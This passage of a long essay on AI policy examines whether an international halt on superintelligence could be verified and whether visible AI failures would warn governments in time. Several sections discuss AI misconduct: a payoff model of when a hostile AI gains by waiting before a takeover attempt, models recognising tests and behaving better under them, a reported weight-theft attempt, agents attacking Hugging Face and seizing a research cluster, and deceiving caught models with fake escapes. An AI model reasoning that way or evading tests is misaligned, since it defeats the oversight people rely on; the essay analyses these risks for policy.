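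Newer estimates tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale and found faster gains than earlier work had. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range from several-fold to tenfold or more, and calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. This estimate may be too high, because developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests.

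Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times as much computation today as the treaty allows. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, the gap closes after log(100)/log(g) years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Where the rate comes from | Time until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | A middle value, within the range given by Epoch AI | 2.6 years |
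| 16 times | Low end of the estimate by MIRI | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | High end of the same estimate | 1.1 years |

All these rates apply when researchers are free to look for improvements. The agreement would curb that research, but nobody knows how much this would slow the gains. Unless the limit were lowered, gains would have to stay below about 17% a year for a hundredfold gap to last 30 years. A single discovery could also close much of the gap. Ho and co-authors estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Another invention like it would shrink a hundredfold gap to about fourteenfold.

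Treaty officials could lower the limits, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall below one chip within three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and think it would be wrong to try. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that AI itself could speed up these gains. The treaty therefore depends heavily on its research restrictions, which are probably the hardest part to verify.

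### Secret projects

Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its buildings, heat and power supply. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000 chips, and think one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A hidden cluster of 100 chips could reach the 10^24 limit in about four months. If a dangerous model needs 100 times that much computation, the same cluster would take 32 years, and 1,000 chips would take just over three. A government that wanted the model within months would need roughly 10,000 chips, which others could probably detect. But if efficiency tripled each year, then after two years 1,000 chips could do the job in about four months.

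A weakness of the treaty's inspection rules is that the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. Any member may ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members are those two countries. If one of them used its veto, the other would no doubt be alarmed, but it would have to rely on its spies to learn more.

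Secret research is even harder to detect. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely new approach to AI, and whistleblowers might be the only way to find out about it.

### No final victory

The wartime coalitions had an enemy that could retreat or surrender. The halt agreement would have to ensure that nothing happened, every year, without a single failure. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not met that standard. It probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs.

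Suppose, again only as an illustration, that someone had a 1% chance each year of building superintelligence despite the halt. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one success would be about 26%. If superintelligence were certain to be built without the halt, and had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe whoever built it, the halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to about 2.6%. That is a large reduction, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it was worth what the world would give up.

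Scher and colleagues describe how the halt might end. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked. Governments would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the new systems. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at this research, and that any that are may not be safe to use.

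They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option to extend it for decades in case five years isn't enough. The burden would grow over time. The ban on improving AI chips, for example, would affect an industry whose main companies employ about a million people. Each new American president and Chinese leader would have to accept this burden again, with no defeated enemy to justify it.

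### Deterrence as an alternative

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which the threat of sabotage keeps states from racing to develop advanced AI. This standoff, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, would not require a lengthy treaty negotiation. Rivals would have good reason to carry out the threat whether the racing state seemed likely to lose control of its system or to use it to dominate them.

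Sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering with a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments are already close to this situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times longer.

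The big advantage of deterrence over a coalition is that neither government has to be convinced that its own AI is dangerous. Each needs to fear only its rival's success, and both already do, so t_clear matters much less.

But states would struggle to decide when a project had gone too far. AI improves in many small steps, and a state might never find one that seemed worth a missile strike. If the United States and China advanced at the same pace, neither would threaten to dominate the other, and both could approach loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a period in which states would have reasons to accept inspections, and do not want it to last for decades.

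They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted includes both, so the two plans are more similar than they first appear. The treaty would add a limit that everyone knows in advance, and inspectors who could show that a data centre was harmless before anyone attacked it.

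### Why it matters whether people think AI can be stopped

Whether people think they can defeat a threat also affects whether they take it seriously. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who receive a frightening message, such as a health warning, judge how serious the threat is, how likely it is to affect them, whether any response would work, and whether they could manage it. If they see a serious threat and a workable response, they tend to act. If they see no workable response to a serious threat, they tend to control their fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. For example, a smoker who is sure he can't quit may decide that doctors exaggerate the risks of smoking.

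Officials who hear that superintelligence would be unbeatable and that nobody can stop companies from building it are in much the same position as the smoker. Witte's model describes individuals, and governments employ people to think about unpleasant possibilities, so the model may not fully apply to them. But leaders and voters are individuals too, and they might take the warning more seriously if it came with a believable plan.

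Governments that accept the danger could still join the race if they think it can't be stopped, much as some Greek cities sided with Persia because they expected it to win. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for building AI, saying that others would do so without him. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who must choose between risking everyone's death and losing to a rival will take the risk. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

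Whether a state should join a halt can depend on how likely it thinks the halt is to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100 to a state. Otherwise, winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth −10. A state that races with an even chance of winning has an expected value of −10. Joining a halt that works is worth 0, but if the halt fails and the state's rival wins, the expected value is −19. The state should join only if it thinks the halt has at least a 47% chance of working. Two governments that agree completely about the danger could still make opposite choices if one put that chance at 60% and the other at 30%.

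Governments could raise that figure before they agree about the danger. Scher and colleagues suggest starting now with trial inspections and research into chips that can report how their owners use them. If American and Chinese inspectors had already counted the chips in a few of the other country's data centres, both governments would have a better idea of whether a halt could work.

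## Why expect the evidence to arrive in time?

Developers will build many AI systems too weak to defeat humanity before they build one that could, and some of the weak ones will probably misbehave visibly. If so, governments can learn about the danger from failures they survive. MIRI's essay discusses this hope in a sentence or two. Other writers have argued for it at length, and some think governments could act without any disaster.

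### Weaker systems come first

Christiano (2018) made the best-known case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that somebody will build slightly worse versions of a very powerful AI before the AI itself, because they are easier to build. Those versions would already be strong enough to transform the economy and the balance of military power.

Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only by comparison. His test, as quoted by AI Impacts, is that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and nobody could overlook a change that large.

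*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), gives a reason to expect evidence from failed attacks as well as from weaker systems. An AI planning to seize power has to guess when it is strong enough. It can't wait for certainty, because its developer may replace it or another AI may act first. Among many such AIs, the first to attack will be the one that most overestimates its chances, and it will probably lose.

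In titotal's simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each need ten years to prepare, and their estimates of that time average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, and the first attacker is never close to ready. With ten AIs, the first attack comes at around 7.5 years and is still nearly always premature. With three, the first attacker has a fair chance of being ready.

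This result depends on the AIs guessing independently. If each has an even chance of guessing too low, the chance that all n of them wait long enough is (1/2)^n, which is 1 in 8 for three AIs and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. But a thousand copies of one model might all make the same guess, and then the chance of no early attack is 50%, the same as for a single AI. titotal counts successive versions of a model as separate AIs, which is reasonable if retraining changes their judgement.

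The argument also depends on hostile AIs being fairly common. titotal accepts that if few AIs would turn on humans, there would be few failed attacks to warn people of the danger, though people would then have many trustworthy AIs to help them. Warnings could also come from criminals or from honest mistakes, such as titotal's example of a military drone that takes a paintball game for a battle.

In a written exchange from 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much people would learn from weaker AI systems before stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky granted that weaker systems would come first, but doubted that their effects would be proportionate or that they would be around for long. He pointed out that about an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. He also noted that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have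 not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly.

The years since have mostly favoured Christiano. Language models became useful gradually, and the agents of 2026 could break into companies but couldn't resist a shutdown. We can't infer from this that the last steps will be gradual too. Christiano would be proved wrong if a single training run took a model from failing at week-long projects to outplanning its overseers, but that evidence might come too late for anyone to use.

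Progress could also be gradual without looking gradual in economic statistics. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* appeals to Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did half of a company's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the company would work only twice as fast. AI might therefore have little effect on GDP until it could do nearly everything. Tests and security incidents would probably give earlier warning than growth figures.

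Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any warning has to come from a much weaker system. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their book, treats this as a reason to doubt that people would respond by stopping superintelligence. They therefore disagree with titotal mainly about what people would learn from an early failure.

### How long would the warning last?

METR rates AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons can be used to estimate roughly how many months of warning gradual progress would give.

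Suppose that an AI able to handle 40-hour tasks, or a week's work, can fail in a way that governments notice. Suppose also that an AI needs to handle 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work, before it could succeed in taking over. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(2,000 / 40) = log₂(50) ≈ 5.6.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated doubling times close to four months. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The table multiplies each doubling time by the number of doublings and shows how the result changes if the second threshold is lower or higher.

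| Tasks an AI must handle to succeed | Doublings after 40 hours | Warning if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours (five weeks' work) | 2.3 | 7 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year's work) | 5.6 | 16 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 10,000 hours (five years' work) | 8.0 | 23 months | 32 months | 56 months |

Both thresholds are guesses. Nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to be able to complete to take over, or whether task length is the right measure. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not say with confidence when a model had passed 40 hours, let alone 2,000. The doubling times come from shorter tasks and may not hold for longer ones.

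AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the gap. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the 23 months would shrink to about 14. A shortage of chips or money would lengthen the gap.

Governments couldn't use all of this time, because the count starts when a model becomes able to fail visibly. The model then has to fail, and somebody has to notice. OpenAI took eleven days to notice what its agents were doing in July, and companies in Manifold's list took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. If negotiating a treaty took another two years once the danger was clear, the middle row of the table would leave enough time only at the slowest pace.

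If the attack on Hugging Face was the visible failure, the warning period began in July 2026. A 16-month warning would then run out in November 2027, a 23-month warning in June 2028 and a 40-month warning in November 2029. These dates are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Slower progress would lengthen the warning, by 5.6 months in the middle row for each month added to the doubling time. People who oppose a halt could still want slower progress for that reason.

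### Do people respond to a danger they can see?

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher who wrote with Scher) expected people to think ahead about the danger and often to listen to experts. He thought AI would improve noticeably over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate failures and study them, and that people would naturally care about preventing AI from killing everyone. He complained that many stories about AI catastrophe instead assume an "inattentive humanity" that does little about the danger until it is too late.

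Barnett's evidence came from 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain organised an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. AI had done little harm by then. Barnett thought impressive new language models, rather than campaigners, had prompted most of this activity. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

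Public concern has held up better since then than government action. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Barnett's forecast still has years to run. But he also expected rules to get stricter as AI improved, and a change of president was enough to reverse Biden's order.

Barnett was right to doubt that the public would quickly lose interest in AI incidents. He discusses a 2022 story by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which AI models do things like hack a large computing cluster, and the public forgets within days, as it might forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected that people would react much more to AI than to oil spills, which they understand, because AI is unfamiliar and keeps getting stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's research clusters, and in September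 commentators were still discussing the public's fear of agent swarms. This is only one case, but it fits Schubert's prediction better than Hobbhahn's.

The coalition argument depends on a stronger claim than Barnett made. He expected regulation but saw no strong evidence that the world needed an indefinite pause. He worried more about hasty rules, such as a 1998 American copyright law that made it a crime to break digital locks even for people who infringed no copyright. Society could respond much as he predicted, with mandatory tests and inspections, without coming close to halting AI development.

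He did think that if deception proved extremely hard to detect, evidence of this would accumulate and regulators would adapt. MIRI gives a similar reply to the objection about clarity, though he doubts that the evidence will support MIRI. If a severe incident with a clear explanation were followed by looser rules in the countries that lead in AI, that would count heavily against both his view and MIRI's.

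### Is a disaster necessary?

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was taboo and researchers feared that discussing it would hurt their careers. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that the taboo has since weakened, without any AI disaster.

Krueger argued in 2026 that the world does not need a disaster first. In his experience, concern has grown for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026, though he admits it may not grow fast enough. He thinks most people who aren't worried either haven't paid attention or don't understand the situation. Public statements and less harmful incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, might therefore be enough.

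He also thinks people who expect governments to wait for a catastrophe are comparing AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster like Chernobyl before acting, because it was unlikely to kill them. A single AI failure could kill everyone, including them. Krueger expects leaders who understand this to treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. He cites nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have recognised before anyone had detonated one.

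But governments that recognised the potential of nuclear weapons early responded by building them. After the war, as Krueger says, Washington and Moscow both claimed to want disarmament but disagreed on the details, and clearer evidence of what the bomb could do would not have resolved this. Leaders then lived for decades with arsenals that could have killed them and their families. Fear for their own lives may make leaders take AI seriously, but they will choose a halt only if they think their own country's AI could kill them too.

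If the American or Chinese leader proposed binding joint limits on superintelligence before any accident with mass casualties, that would be strong evidence that Krueger is right. If a leader privately accepted the risk of extinction and sped up development anyway, that would be strong evidence against his view.

In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, Krueger suggests that once people are worried enough to act, they may quickly support drastic measures. He sees a very narrow range of concern between a public too calm to demand much and one so upset that getting rid of advanced AI chips seems moderate. "Stop AI" is easy to understand, and people can support it without trusting experts to get complicated rules right. He thinks many would also dislike a future in which AI made humans obsolete, even if the AI were safe.

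The polls so far suggest that the window is wider than this, since Americans favour slowing AI but not stopping it. Krueger could reply that Americans aren't worried enough yet. One commenter on his essay gives the public a smaller role, in which worried voters show politicians that it is safe to say what many politicians already think. This would help to make those views common knowledge among politicians. Another commenter suspects that leaders see AI as their only chance of reviving the country's fortunes and will gamble on it whatever voters think.

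Krueger's other route to a halt is unemployment. More Americans see a high risk of unemployment than of extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that mass job losses would be harder for companies to dismiss as a fixable glitch than an accident would be. Unions could organise against AI in many countries at once, perhaps with support from small businesses that also felt threatened.

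The job losses would have to be sudden, though. If automation spreads slowly, some workers find new jobs, governments calm the rest with concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred even consider supporting faster automation to provoke a backlash. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and make international cooperation harder.

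They also face a timing problem, because a company could train a dangerous model long before businesses had reorganised around AI. They answer that training is so expensive that investors will insist on profitable products along the way, so rapid automation should come first. That may be true if investors are impatient, but some will fund a company for years in the hope of a much larger profit later. Anger about jobs could also produce the wrong policy. They note that a ban on replacing workers with AI would probably not stop research into more powerful systems.

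### Developers who said they would follow the evidence

Some resistance to strict rules comes from AI companies, but at least one chief executive has said what would change his mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned that heavy regulation often backfires. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but he first wanted "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and enough knowledge of the danger to write rules that would address it. In the meantime, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought governments should start with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices.

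By June, Amodei considered the evidence of AI's risks undeniable and transparency laws insufficient. Anthropic had released a powerful new model, Mythos, and he expected biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" to follow soon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for binding regulation and compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He called for a slowdown in September, after the attack on Hugging Face.

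Amodei therefore did roughly what he had said he would do, which supports the hope that evidence can change minds inside the industry. But he decides for himself when the evidence is strong enough, and his second condition could excuse him from acting on even an obvious danger if it were too poorly understood for anyone to write a precise rule about it. None of his proposals would have stopped Anthropic from building more capable models. A harder test would come if a developer temporarily lost the ability to shut down one of its own models. If Amodei and his competitors still opposed a halt after that, their earlier promises would look much less valuable.

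His change of position is no substitute for a change in Washington or Beijing. American politicians can no longer use the excuse that the whole industry opposes strict rules, but Chinese state media treated his September proposal as an attempt to contain China. Unlike most politicians, he had also worried about AI for years and could see his company's test results before the public did. Even so, he took nearly eight months to move from supporting transparency laws to supporting a coordinated slowdown, about a third of a 23-month warning.

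## Why might the evidence come too late, or fail to convince?

Amodei was already looking for evidence of danger, but most politicians are not. Several of the strongest advocates of a halt therefore advise against waiting for a warning shot. They doubt that governments would recognise one, and some doubt that a really dangerous AI would give any warning.

### Smoke without an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people respond to danger when others are present. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10% did. They also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and in five groups nobody reported the smoke, although it became thick enough to make them cough.

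Someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups of three. If each person had behaved like the lone students, all three would have failed to report it only (1/4)³ of the time, or 1.6%, and someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

Yudkowsky built a 2017 essay about AI around this result. He thinks the students didn't want to look scared over nothing, so each kept a calm face while glancing at the others, who were doing the same. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because an alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He argues that AI has no such alarm, and that no event will make it socially safe for everyone to say that the danger is close.

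Private worry can fail to produce action even when everybody shares it. Ten ministers might all fear superintelligence, but each be willing to call for a halt only if at least four colleagues would join in. If each wrongly believes that only two or three of the others are worried, all ten will say nothing, and their silence will seem to confirm that belief. A public event that showed each minister that the others were worried too could get all ten to speak, even if it told them nothing new about AI.

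Embarrassment may not fully explain why the students stayed in the room. When Latané and Darley interviewed them, many said they had decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam. If other people's calm changed what the students believed, and not just what they dared to do, an alarm for AI would have to convince people that the danger is real as well as make it socially acceptable to act.

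Governments also have advantages that the students lacked. The students had a few minutes among strangers, while American legislators have years and know from polls that most voters are worried. The comparison fits Washington and Beijing better, because neither tells the other what it privately thinks about losing control of AI, and each can see that the other is still building it.

Governments could prepare by agreeing beforehand which signs of danger from AI would count as an alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing Indications and Warning, a method intelligence agencies use to monitor threats. *Artificial Canaries* describes how to choose the signs. Experts jointly map which advances would lead to which others, then pick out the milestones that the largest number of later advances depend on.

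But choosing a warning sign in advance is not enough. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, people around 2010 sometimes argued that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, but nobody had promised to act on those signs, and governments carried on much as before.

### An AI with a reason to behave

An AI with aims its developers would not allow has a reason to wait before acting on them. The developers will retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaves while it is weak, but if it behaves well, they may give it more work and more access, and eventually enough power to defeat them. The system with the most dangerous aims could therefore show the fewest signs of misbehavior.

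Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, staying under human control at 20, and being retrained after a failed attempt at 0. It gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 20%. If it judges its chances correctly and acts as soon as they pass 20%, it will fail about four times in five, so people would probably get a warning. If it can wait until its chances reach 90%, it will fail about one time in ten, so a warning would be less likely.

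titotal's argument was that hostile AIs can't afford to wait, because their developers keep replacing them. Better monitoring pulls the other way. It lowers the chance that an early attempt would succeed, which gives a calculating AI more reason to hold back. A developer with excellent security might then see fewer attempts, and the ones it did see would come from stronger systems. Few developers would give up good security for the sake of better warnings, but they shouldn't treat a quiet year as proof that a model is safe.

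Good behaviour is even harder to interpret when models can detect tests. Developers and outside testers have found that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. If a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and a deceptive one passes just as often because it detects the test, the tester can't use a pass to tell which model they have.

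A sceptic can fairly complain that this argument is very hard to disprove, because bad behaviour counts as evidence of danger and good behaviour is what a hidden danger would look like. Reassuring results would have to come from tests that a model could not recognise as tests, or from a reliable way to read its goals.

There is also good reason to expect some models to reveal their aims. An AI has to be good at hiding its aims from the start to keep them hidden for years, and the models that have tried so far have often been clumsy. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2024, Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights when researchers left it an easy way to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans in writing on a shared board.

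A developer that catches a model misbehaving can learn more by making the misbehaviour appear to succeed. For example, it could let the model copy itself to an outside computer that the developer secretly controls, then watch what the model does next. If the model started looking for money or weapons, that would be far more alarming than a blocked file transfer. This works only if the model doesn't detect the deception, and some agents in the Trajectory Labs experiment detected that they were attacking a copy of a website.

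### Getting used to it

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Microsoft adjusted it, and people turned its threats into jokes. The pseudonymous writer Gwern concluded from the episode that people have to infer that an event was a "warning shot". They observe only a failure that did little harm, from which one person concludes that a disaster nearly happened and another that nothing happened and the danger is overblown.

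Gwern thinks it is circular to promise to worry after a warning shot, because that only means promising to accept the danger once something has convinced you of it. He compares this to arguments about the Cold War, in which the same nuclear near misses persuade some people that the world was lucky and others that the safeguards worked. The reactions to the attack on Hugging Face fit his description. OpenAI called it a warning shot, while the employee who helped write Hugging Face's account said the agent wasn't trying to break anything.

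Reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same event. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, took part in a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise it to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

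Under Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. People who start with lower odds therefore need stronger evidence to reach the same level of belief. The table shows how large the ratio must be to bring people with different starting odds to a 10% probability that the danger is real. At that level, a state might prefer a joint halt if it thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

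| Chance of catastrophe before the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 2.1 |

An ambiguous incident could easily be three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, which would be enough for someone who started at 5%. But hardly any single incident is 111 times as likely. The sceptics in Tetlock's study may also have assumed that governments would respond to a disaster by making AI safer, in which case the small changes in their estimates are weaker evidence of how seriously they would take the disaster.

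*The Lemoine Effect*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an early alarm can discredit later ones. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed after claiming in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each concern first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others rightly dismiss the concern, but they still remember it as foolish when the technology improves. In fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings is a bright red line, but real chatbots first crossed what the supplement calls a "dull reddish-brown line". AI companies responded by training their models not to make such claims.

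The pace of AI progress may make the problem worse. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares a casual reader of the news to a spectator at a racetrack, who sees a blur whether a car is going at an ordinary 150 miles an hour or a remarkable 400. When a more capable model comes out every month or so, few releases stand out enough to make people stop and reassess.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to waiting for a disaster. She finds it callous to hope for one, and she thinks a disaster teaches people very little unless they already understand what it would mean. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and decides that its patients would be better off dead. Several thousand people die, but the news comes from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another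 blames a bad software update. Lawyers choose whichever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on a different explanation or lost interest.

ChatGPT was Elmore's own warning shot, although it had killed nobody. She knew enough about linguistics and computing to be shocked that a machine trained the way it was could hold a conversation, and she changed careers as a result. Most other users lacked that background and found ChatGPT useful. She concludes that campaigners should spend their time explaining the danger now, which would also make people recognize a later disaster as a warning.

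The argument against waiting is persuasive, but it doesn't show that shocks have little effect. Political scientists have long studied "focusing events", sudden crises that push a neglected problem up the agenda. ChatGPT's release was one, though many of the policies it prompted did not last. Public concern has also grown through three years of chatbot scandals, which suggests that people haven't simply got used to them.

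Others defend patching. Air travel became very safe because investigators found the causes of crashes and engineers fixed them, and AI might improve in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that this works only when engineers understand their machine. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. OpenAI, for example, was recently unsure why one of its agents wrote the email-copying scripts.

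### What a useful warning would need

In 2026, researchers at MIRI published a checklist of eight criteria for judging whether an event would lead governments to restrain AI. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone caused with an AI's help and to a cyberattack on services such as water or electricity. The researchers did not grade the last criterion, because it depends little on the type of event, so the bottom row gives the policies governments would most likely turn to.

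| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening | Plausible, because models already help with some dangerous biology | Very plausible, because agents already do most of the work in some attacks |
| Timely | Governments can still prevent the catastrophe | Doubtful, because the crisis could overwhelm them while AI development went on | Probably, if it comes soon |
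| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | People experience a single moment | Yes | Uncertain, because attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believed | Yes | Doubtful, unless the damage or the AI's role is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI | People accept that AI was involved | Hard to establish | Fairly easy to establish |
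| Backlash | People turn against AI development | Weak, because AI would help to fight the disease | Weak, because AI would help to defend against the next attack |
| Response available | A suitable policy is ready | Vaccines, protective equipment and checks on orders of DNA | Stronger defences, many of them using AI |

A pandemic would frighten people, but investigators would struggle to connect it with AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza came from. Investigators would also have to show that an AI had made a real difference to whoever released the virus. The company that ran the model could provide the relevant conversations only if it had kept them, recognised them and was willing to hand them over. A careful criminal would spread the questions over several accounts, or use a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

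Even with proof, governments might respond by building more AI. Companies already promote their models as a way to find drugs and vaccines, which would be most attractive during a pandemic. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* imagines companies arguing that the real danger was bad people with AI, so society needs a better AI to defend itself. If the criminal had tricked a model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have recognized the trick.

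Covid-19 is a discouraging precedent. It caused between 15 million and 35 million more deaths than normal, yet governments have bought few of the stockpiles and ventilation systems that would help against the next pandemic. Some biologists had warned for years about laboratory leaks, especially from gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Very few people do this work, so stopping it would have caused little disruption. In August 2025 it was still continuing around the world with few restrictions, although the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it.

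A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own model had done most of the work, and investigators of a later breach at nine Mexican government agencies could tell from the speed of the coding that an AI agent was involved. But people expect cyberattacks. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security industry remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, made a much bigger impression because drivers had to queue for petrol, although the hackers had reached only the company's billing systems.

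An attack like this might speed up AI development. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that let its model carry out attacks also make the model essential for defence. A victim would want the best defensive AI it could get, and quickly. If the attacker were a hostile state, people would direct much of their anger at that state. Opinion might turn against AI itself only if attacks continued for so long that people stopped believing in AI defences.

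Technical experts and security officials may also respond to different warnings. A model that copies its own weights would alarm many AI researchers, but an official might see it as a fault that the company found and fixed. Officials are more likely to react to a new weapon or a sudden military advantage, but those are also reasons to want the technology. If AI-written software let one drone defeat ten ordinary ones, generals would pay attention and respond by ordering more drones with that software.

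The more strictly one reads the checklist, the more discouraging it is. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, it would meet them all about 17% of the time. With five such events, the chance that at least one would meet all eight is about 60%. If the chance per criterion were 60% instead of 80%, the chance that at least one of the five would meet them all would be only 8%. The criteria are not really independent, since a visceral event is also likely to be sudden, so these figures probably understate the chance of an event meeting all eight.

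Not every criterion seems necessary, either. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. In the same way, politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence might get one after a much simpler AI caused a disaster. This makes preparation more important than attribution, at least if the right people have prepared, because a general who wants more military AI can use the same disaster to push for it.

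The checklist's timeliness requirement is the hardest to judge. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that governments could entirely lose the ability to restrain AI. He recommends taking fairly cheap measures now to preserve that ability, which would help whether the warning comes early or late.

### When rivals warn each other

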